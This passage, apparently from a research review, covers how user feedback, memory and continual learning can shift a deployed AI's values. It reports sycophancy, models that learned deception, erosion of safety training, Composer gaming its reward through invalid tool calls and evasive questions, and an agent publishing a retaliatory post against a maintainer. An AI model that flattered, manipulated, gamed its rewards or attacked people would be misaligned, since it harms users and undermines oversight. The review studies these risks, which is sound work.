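| False social media posts, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| False social media posts, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known figure from the paper, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise of about three percentage points from a low base. Llama's false posts became less common. The paper's summary also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although Qwen's own gain in votes was 2.4%.

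In at least one case, the gains in approval carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The pursuit of approval may not have caused all of the extra falsehoods, though. When Qwen trained on winning sales pitches, its misrepresentations rose by more than half, but it became no more popular. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Comparing them with a copy trained on randomly picked messages would show how much of the change came from training a model on its own writing.

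### When the lesson has nothing to do with values

Feedback can also change a value that no user reacted to. For example, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests after learning something harmless, which developers call erosion of safety training. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users don't intend it, and the agents that Shao and colleagues trained on their own tasks became less safe in a similar way. A likely reason is that refusals depend on the same weights as ordinary tasks, and training that rewards only finished tasks does nothing to preserve the refusals.

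Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to behave harmfully or deceptively on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A common explanation is that the examples make the model more likely to act as a certain kind of character, even on other subjects. According to El and Zou's review, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a very small addition to a model's weights. Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty for departing from the original model reduced the effect but also made the model perform worse.

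Williams and colleagues' advice model learned to lie about bookings, which shows that bad behavior learned from user feedback can spread from one setting to another. However, its training rewarded plainly harmful replies, and we know much less about the effects of feedback that looks harmless.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a possible test case, a system that updates a model's weights while people use it. A reward model uses each user's next message to score the previous reply as good, bad or neutral, and extracts a hint if the user says what should have been different. In one simulation, a student uses the assistant for homework and objects whenever an answer looks AI-written, for example because it has bold text or numbered lists.

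The assistant appears to learn only a plainer style, but the student wants that style in order to hide the use of AI. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the experiment as an example of a learning agent with poor incentives. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the assistant satisfied the student, so their results don't show whether it also became more willing to help people deceive others.

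Developers can normally remove such examples before training or add others to balance them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers lose much of this control when a model learns during deployment, because the model's work determines what it learns from.

### Repeating character training

Character training tries to give an assistant a stable personality and values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a small amount of this training every day in a deployment cycle like Cursor's, before each new version goes out. The cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe has no such step, so the proposal is still only an idea.

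Supporters of character training are cautiously optimistic that better versions of it will make an assistant's personality hard to override, even with much further training. The experimental evidence so far is less encouraging. User feedback overrode Llama's safety training within a few rounds, and adding fresh safety data in every round did not restore it in the therapy setting. Extra safety training also did little for Shao and colleagues' self-trained model.

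None of these experiments used a frontier model, and general safety examples differ from training designed to build a character, so a modern assistant's values might be much more stable. But in Williams and colleagues' experiments, added safety data improved benchmark scores while the harm continued. Researchers testing a modern assistant would therefore need to check its replies to the kinds of users it had been learning from, including small groups, rather than rely on a general test of character.

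### Weights and memory compared

The experiments measure different things, so it is hard to say whether weight updates change values more than stored notes do. In Jain and colleagues' study, memory profiles raised sycophancy by up to 45 percentage points. When feedback changed the weights, El and Zou's single pass of training moved most rates of falsehood by a point or two, while Williams and colleagues' repeated rounds turned safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour. The kind of feedback and the number of rounds seem to matter at least as much as whether the feedback changes the weights or the notes.

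The routes differ more clearly in how long a change lasts and whom it reaches. Unlike a user's notes, a change to the weights applies to anyone who resembles the people the model learned from. Later training can overwrite such a change. Kongsilp's models rehearsed only their 150 most recent training examples each night, so they gradually lost what they had learned from older ones.

Weight updates can be easy to undo if they are stored separately from the original model. Kongsilp kept the original model frozen and stored everything it learned in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Removing the adapter would restore the original model at once, but would also discard everything useful it had learned. Waiting for new feedback to repair the damage worked badly, and the model never recovered in the year-long runs where it chose its own lessons.

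Wang and colleagues compared both routes on one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but only on matters of style. Besides the student, they simulated a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions it took before the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row.

| Arrangement | Weight updates | Mem0 (notes) | Cognee (notes) |
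|---|---|---|---|
| Three users share one model | 10.3 sessions | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Each user has a separate model | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Weight updates were faster only when the users shared a model, probably because what the model learned from one user helped with the others. An unwanted lesson from one user could also affect the others. The comparison did not measure how long the preferences lasted or how easily a developer could remove them.

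Jin and colleagues also combined the two routes by giving the model a summary of each user while they trained its weights, but none of these studies, including theirs, compares how the two routes affect values. To make that comparison, researchers could give two copies of a model the same users and the same objections to its refusals, then save notes for one copy and update the weights of the other. They could measure each copy's refusals with those users and with strangers, remove the notes or the update, and measure again. A third copy with both notes and updated weights would show whether training can turn an ordinary note about a user into a signal to behave badly, as it did in the therapy experiment.

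## Evidence from real users and deployed products

In the training experiments, researchers decided what simulated users would reward, but whether feedback makes a real product more harmful depends on what real people reward.

### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven models whose weights anyone can download. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments. The researchers counted how many replies endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do, considering only replies that clearly took a side.

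| Requests | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts whose authors Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to a table in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people affirmed users' actions 39.1% of the time when giving personal advice, while the models did so between 77.2% and 94.3% of the time. The models averaged 87.4%, which is 48 points above the human rate and about 2.2 times as high.

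The researchers don't explain how they got 49, but it matches the average of their figures for the three sets of requests (48, 51 and 47). The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the phrase "49 percent more often", which understates the gap if read literally.

The measure leaves out replies that did not clearly take a side. On personal advice, these made up 57 to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 68% of human replies. When the researchers counted every reply, nine of the 11 models still explicitly endorsed users more often than people did. Popular Reddit comments may also be harsher than a friend's advice, which would widen the measured gap between models and people.

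### Which replies people prefer

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unacceptable.

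After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher, reported more trust in the model, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the imagined disputes, the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

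These experiments did not include a neutral model, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They therefore show that people prefer an AI that backs them to one that condemns them, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice. The researchers asked people whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice.

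People don't seem to want an assistant that is more agreeable than the ones they already have. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with 398 people, who used it to discuss policy or improve their emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. When simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Yet the human participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

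In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to an AI. People found a more sycophantic version of the AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models from eight companies.

These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of current assistants and then levels off or falls. In the drift rule, the pressure p would shrink as an assistant approached that level, so ratings alone might not push it much further. But a developer who made the assistant less agreeable would get lower ratings. The level probably depends on the subject, since people may want more agreement about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

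Users of a real product also rate some potentially harmful conversations favourably. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

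That doesn't prove people were rewarding the harm. Someone in distress may give a thumbs up because the assistant was kind, and people who rate chats may differ from those who don't. Praise written in the chat has a similar problem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of real conversations and found that prompts associated with positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. A developer who trained only on praised replies would therefore be using an unusual sample of requests.

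### When the people giving feedback change

An assistant may also change the people who rate it. If it makes a user more certain of an opinion, the user may later give lower ratings to replies that question the opinion. The source of the feedback would then have changed, as it did for Bob and the conspiracy theories.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report experiments in which brief conversations with deliberately sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, the same research found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes.

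Even an ordinary assistant can make people overconfident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used a default GPT model became more confident, by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, but got no closer to the correct rule. The proposed explanation is that the model offered examples that fitted each person's guess, which made the guess look better supported than it was.

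Conlon and Schwardmann found the reverse in their wider range of tasks. They asked people which way they were leaning, then compared the final choices of those who had talked to an AI with those of people who had not. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because its replies also contained useful information. The more sycophantic version lost most of this effect, but it did not push people further apart than if they had used no AI.

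Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected AI advice to push people apart in these tasks. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions on policy, but the accuracy-first version was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce people's confidence.

All of these experiments measured effects soon after a conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in people's moral judgements could persist for at least two weeks, but it tested chatbots that steered people in a particular direction rather than chatbots that agreed with what people already believed.

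Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer, three-week experiment with 1,364 people in four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had none. The researchers cleared the chat history after each conversation, so any lasting change had to be in the people rather than the AI.

Participants with the agreeable AI felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble, and their certainty in their own views did not grow over the sessions. The clearest change was in whom they wanted to ask about personal problems.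 This could affect the feedback a company receives by bringing it more users who value being understood.

Real chats provide some evidence that models and users influence each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. In the WildChat conversations, the ideas in users' messages became less diverse after new GPT versions came out, and the loss persisted. But a new release can also attract different users or encourage different tasks. Following the same people through a release would help separate these explanations.

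The most extreme cases are users who become deluded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots told such users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages. The figure comes from conversations that had already gone badly, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chats. But many of these users probably welcomed the praise, so a developer who trained on their reactions might reward the chatbot for giving it.

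### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of user feedback contributing to an unwanted change in a deployed model. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

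OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

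Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. In an invented example, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal but 1.5 points more on users' ratings. If ratings count for 30% of the total and the primary signal for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.25 points. Now suppose two changes each raise the ratings' share by 8 percentage points. A developer who tested either change alone would see the honest reply still win, by 0.05 points, but with both changes the flattering reply would win by 0.15.

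OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results from users. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on training that also rewards approval, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in both.

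OpenAI said it had seen cases where a user's stored information made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In the later study of 38 students, short memory profiles made some models much more agreeable. These findings are compatible, because the study used its own profiles and instructions, and OpenAI gave no figures for its product.

The update counts as drift relative to the previous version, since OpenAI had not decided to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence of a feedback loop. In a full loop, users would rate the new model, the next model would learn from those ratings, and the flattery would grow. OpenAI withdrew this version within days, so the public evidence covers only one training update and its consequences. Social feedback contributed to the problem and, through public complaints, also helped correct it.

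No one outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. Retraining the model without that signal but with the same changes to memory and data would help answer the question. OpenAI has not published such a test, or a measure of how sycophantic the model was before and after the update.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let personality problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer some users an early test phase. OpenAI did at least some of this. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included sycophancy tests and reported that, in early measurements in ChatGPT, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. A company can therefore reduce sycophancy while still collecting feedback, if it measures the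 behaviour and acts on the results.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor's feedback loop is much faster and can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. Composer has learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls and by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits. The reward for Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, helps explain why Composer asks questions instead of making those edits.

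Tab suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complex version of this reward, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes amount to about 1% more accepted suggestions, so users got roughly the same amount of help with fewer interruptions.

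In this case Cursor wanted the model to hold back when it was unsure. Composer also learned to hold back, by asking questions, but in situations where Cursor did not want it to. Some of the questions were useful, but asking one never reduced Composer's reward, so training did not discourage it from asking more. The same kind of incentive could teach an assistant to avoid difficult moral questions if users punish unwelcome answers more than evasive ones.

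Speed matters because these training methods work best with feedback on the version that the developer is about to update. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older feedback is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens from real use because individual reactions are noisy.

If Cursor compared each version only with the last, small losses could add up, as with a moving reference model. At one release every five hours, a desirable behaviour that fell by 0.1% with each release would fall by about 13% in a month. Cursor tracked Composer's editing rate across many versions, but it has not published a similar record for refusals or honesty.

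Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will judge the finished work. They are also exploring versions of the model that learn from particular organisations. Each version could then pick up its own users' habits, which a test of the general model might miss.

### Tay and the personas that users keep

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early but often misleading example of users changing an AI. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. In some of the worst messages, Tay was repeating users' words on request, which required no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not publish enough detail to show how much Tay had learned from its users. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for about 40 million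 people in China, so contact with the public did not inevitably lead to such messages.

Some chatbot users try to preserve a persona they like. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay from September 2025, Adele Lopez collected public examples, many of them from Reddit. In these examples, a persona emerged over long conversations, often with GPT-4o, and talked about spirals, consciousness and its bond with the user. Users saved text that described the persona and pasted it into new chats, sometimes with another company's model. Some also shared prompts so that others could produce a similar persona.

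All of this can happen without changing the model's weights. The user chooses which replies to save, and the saved text makes similar replies more likely next time. If people share the personas they find most appealing, those personas can spread even though no developer trained a model to produce them. The personas in Lopez's examples have a lot in common, which might be due to this copying or to tendencies GPT-4o already had. To help show what sustains a persona, researchers could test the same model with the saved text but without the user, and then with the user but without the saved text.

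Lopez's examples come from people who chose to post about their chatbots, so they can't show how common the practice is. But many other users also become attached to a model's character. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company soon restored the older model for paying users. Users can therefore help keep a model's values in use as well as change them.

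### Agents that edit their own personality files

An agent can also save a description of itself. OpenClaw, the agent platform from the password experiment, gives each agent a text file called SOUL.md that sets out its character and principles. The agent reads the file at the start of a session. In the standard version, the agent is invited to revise the file as it learns who it is, and asked to tell the user when it does. Any revision affects how the agent behaves in later sessions, including what it decides to revise next.

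The best-known case began in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog and later published an account from the agent's anonymous operator.

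The operator shared the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The operator did not know exactly where some of the lines had come from, but suspected that the agent had added them after joining Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, contact with other agents changed its written principles, and those principles may have contributed to the attack on Shambaugh. But this account depends on the memory of one anonymous person, the operator, who had written other parts of the file.

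Dated copies of every version would have shown who wrote what. Researchers could also have tested whether the edits made an angry post more likely by giving the same model the rejected code change, with the original file in some runs and the edited file in others.

### The missing long-run record

No public study has followed the values of one deployed system for years while real users gave it feedback. The closest is by Sharma and colleagues, who found that among Claude chats that users had given feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025.

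That was also when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model. The people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal problems. The measure also describes whole conversations, so it reflects the user's requests as much as the model's values.

A product can also change while its name stays the same. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o under that name in the year since its launch. If a user saw its answers change over that year, the cause could have been new weights, a new system prompt, a growing memory or a change in the user's own questions.

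Developers could start a long-term record now by giving every version of a system the same set of requests, with and without the memories of consenting users. Cursor's chart of how often Composer edits code is an example of such a record, limited to one behavior of one model.

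## Arguments over whether deployed values should change

A long-term record could show that an assistant refuses fewer requests than it did two years ago, but not whether this change is desirable. The decline might be a failure of control, or the assistant might have adapted to a change in society's views.

### The case for following living norms

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that developers misunderstand how people come to behave well. Developers usually collect people's preferences, or write down principles, and train a model to fit them. Hadfield thinks people behave acceptably mainly because they keep track of what their community approves and punishes, which can change quickly. For example, someone who learned the customs on face masks in 2019 and then stopped paying attention would soon have been out of date.

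Written instructions also leave gaps. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could cost money or damage the worker's reputation. A robot trained only to move boxes would knock it over. Societies fill larger gaps with institutions, such as the courts that decide what "due process" means in a new case. According to an article in Lawfare, AI constitutions have no independent body to settle disputes over their meaning, and they don't come from a democratic process.

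Hadfield therefore wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to enter a community and work out what it accepts. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguish this from normative compliance, which means following a community's rules even when nobody would punish a violation. A system with only competence would be like Kelman's students who agreed with the powerful speaker only when the speaker would see their answers.

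They also propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would set standards, produce training examples and answer agents' questions as they arise. For example, an elected official might urge a shop's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. A trade association could set a standard for its members' agents to resist political pressure, and an agent could refer harder cases to a jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's answer.

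This plan does not require a model's weights to change during deployment. An agent could have a fixed tendency to follow legitimate rules and look up the current ones before it acts. Its behaviour would change whenever the rules did, but this would not be drift, because someone with the authority to change the rules would have decided to. Training a model on thumbs-up ratings is a very different way to keep it up to date.

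### Can models work out a community's rules?

The evidence so far suggests that current models are bad at learning norms from others' reactions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Hadfield, had a small model join two other agents in answering difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The study's 48 rules were arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so the newcomer could not have known them from training.

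Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a frontier model. They did better with an added module that studied the other agents' answers and edited the newcomer's answers to match. But the modules that followed the rule better also copied more of the other agents' harmless quirks.

The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting answers to 200 words and giving the other agents wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the best-performing module model, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

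A model with this weakness could adopt its users' prejudices as well as their manners. The results are weaker evidence against Hadfield's proposed institutions, which would state their rules openly. Real communities also explain many of their rules, and the experiment tested word games rather than moral norms.

### Would fixed values preserve today's mistakes?

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never list everything they value, so any fixed list will leave out something they later recognise as important. For example, AI systems built in 2026 might give too little weight to the welfare of digital minds. If people came to care about it by 2050, the systems might be too entrenched in government for anyone to change them. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) similarly argue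 that AI should adapt as societies change their priorities, such as by giving more weight to the environment.

The 2050 scenario is a forecast that depends on nobody being able to replace the system. Fixed weights alone do not create that problem, because a developer can release a new version next month. The argument is therefore stronger against values that nobody can revise than against values that stay fixed between releases.

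Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give the argument a mathematical form. In their model, changing circumstances keep altering which values serve people best. People gradually adapt, but each has a personal assistant that pulls them towards its picture of their past values. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, people's values end up behind by

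lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here w is how quickly people adapt on their own, α is the assistant's influence on its user, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of the user. With the paper's default of 0.1 for both α and λ, the lag is double what it would be without an assistant. Raising α to 0.4 makes it five times as long as without an assistant, and raising λ to 0.4 as well returns it to double.

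Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in the best values. People with a weak assistant recovered quickly, while those with a strong one stayed far from the new best values and kept using the assistant because it still agreed with them. The researchers call this lock-in, but in their equations people always catch up eventually. At the default settings, the slow final part of the recovery takes nearly three times as long with α at 0.5 as with α at 0.1.

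The result depends on the assumption that people left alone will move towards better values. Under that assumption, any influence from an assistant does harm, so the model supports making assistants less influential as much as making them more adaptable. But if a society were becoming more cruel, an assistant that slowed the change would be useful, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. Their model also describes an assistant's picture of its user, not the values the assistant acquired in training. Nobody has yet observed this kind of lock-in in a real population.

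### When approval is a bad guide

The essay *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* considers a system in which each community continually adjusts its own model through feedback, while weaker feedback from all of humanity keeps any one model from becoming too extreme. The essay questions whether this would be safe, because majorities have often been wrong and a model trained on approval might treat popular beliefs as true. It argues that someone who thinks eating meat is wrong should be able to reason from that view with an AI, even if 90% of people disagree. A possible remedy is to reward a model for pointing out that a view is disputed, without rewarding it for taking a side.

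A group can also reach a wrong conclusion when its members are sincere and have good evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proves this for a simple case where many people estimate the same quantity. Each person makes observations and tells a shared AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, even though it includes their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

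The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI. If the product is above 1, the group becomes increasingly confident in a false answer, even though everyone keeps receiving good evidence. With 100 people, the product is 1 if trust is 0.1 in each direction and 4 if it is 0.2. The proof assumes that people never talk to one another or notice the double counting. According to the paper, trust in each individual also probably falls as a group grows.

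The two models support nearly opposite advice. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant that learns faster from its user does less harm. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, an AI that learns more strongly from its users is more likely to lock in a mistake. The models differ mainly in where people's opinions come from. Fast learning helps if people keep discovering things for themselves, but it is dangerous if much of what they believe came from the AI.

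Developers would therefore need to tell good changes of mind from bad ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. A list of preferences can't show the difference because it leaves out people's reasons, so it would record the rejection of slavery as just another shift in taste. Values written as plain text have a different weakness, since political slogans can take them over. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind values, but say this work is still mostly theoretical.

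Hadfield accepts that some communities have terrible values, but calls this a human problem that engineers can't solve by choosing good values for everyone. Hadfield thinks doing so would be undemocratic and wouldn't last. This is a serious objection to leaving the choice to a company, but it leaves developers without guidance on what an agent should do when it enters a community with cruel norms.

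### Three forecasts of how values could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which an agent's values might change in use without anyone intending it.

Developers could lose control over what an agent learns once it learns from its work. People respond to the incentives of their jobs too. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. Of the three forecasts, this one has the most experimental support, since Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate simulated users who rewarded them for it. It is still a prediction that this would happen to a frontier model in ordinary work.

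An agent could also reflect on its values and reorganise them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, in which an agent comes to see many of its old values as cases of a simpler, broader one. An agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet situations where these goals conflict, and it might respond by ranking one above the others. Developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it hopes Claude will reach values it endorses after careful thought, and that it wants to know if Claude disagrees.

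Such conclusions used to disappear when a chat ended, but an agent with lasting memory can save them and build on them. The results could be good, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a decision to end suffering by killing everyone who might suffer. There is no direct evidence that a deployed agent has reorganised its values in this way and, according to the article, several other researchers disagree with its view of how likely agents are to reflect on their goals.

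Finally, values could spread between copies of a model. The personas that Lopez described needed people to copy text between chats, but agents that share a memory could pass values on without human help. Coding agents that work from the same instruction file are an early example of shared memory. Alex Mallen, another AI researcher, argues that values that favour gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. This is also a forecast, and the experiments on agents learning from one another support it only weakly.

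### Why some researchers prefer readable updates

The article favors having agents learn through bounded updates stored as readable text. The bounds keep an agent from moving arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. If an agent writes down a new conclusion about its goals, a person or another model can read it and delete it. A filter can check what the agent decided to keep, as well as what it saw. Readable memories might also make an agent safer by giving overseers more to inspect and helping the agent explain its past actions.

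Text-based learning has drawbacks. Text is easy to copy, so an agent could start new agents with the same personality files without stealing any weights. Text may also be too limited for some work. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks inventing new fields of knowledge would require changes to the weights. If agents that learn through their weights turn out to be much more capable, competition could push companies to release them. The same group's *angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore suggests research to make text-based learning more competitive.

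The experiments on stored experience also suggest that people can read an agent's notes without seeing how they will change its behavior. Someone checking the strategies that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse less often might have found nothing wrong with them. Reading the notes therefore can't replace a comparison with the same agent run without memory.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, predicted that agents with memory would acquire new beliefs that changed their behaviour. Herd said researchers could start testing this without waiting for more capable agents. The memory experiments have since confirmed that notes can change behaviour, but they have not shown where an agent's beliefs would end up after years of reflection, which Herd considers very hard to predict.

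### Safety evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues for fixed weights on practical grounds. A government institute that tests a frozen model tests the model people will use, but if the model keeps learning after release, the institute's report describes an earlier version. For example, a coding assistant might learn how to exploit security holes from legitimate conversations with security researchers. A report that had found its abilities limited would then be outdated, even though no one had attacked the model.

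In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan likewise warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single unchanging model. The Oxford essay, from January 2026, says continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, so it describes a future risk for them. Agents with long memories raise a similar problem even if their weights stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers would struggle to invent a realistic memory, since real ones contain long chains of connected events.

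Continuous testing could teach the model to pass the tests rather than to be safe, if the model also learned from them. The essay suggests four other responses but says that none is fully developed, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Proposal | Purpose | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on drift | To trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the tested version | A saved copy of that version, a measure of distance and an agreed threshold |
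| Update logs | To let investigators trace how behaviour changed | Dated records of what the model learned, with protection for users' private information |
| Separate stable and adaptable parts | To keep learning from overwriting safety behaviour | A design in which the adaptable part cannot override the stable part |
| Continuous certification | To replace a single approval with repeated checks | Lasting access for regulators, tests kept out of training and the power to stop updates |

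A limit on drift could miss the most worrying changes. If a model began to manipulate 2% of its users and treated everyone else as before, the average rate of manipulation would rise by at most two percentage points. Drift would have to be measured separately for small groups of users.

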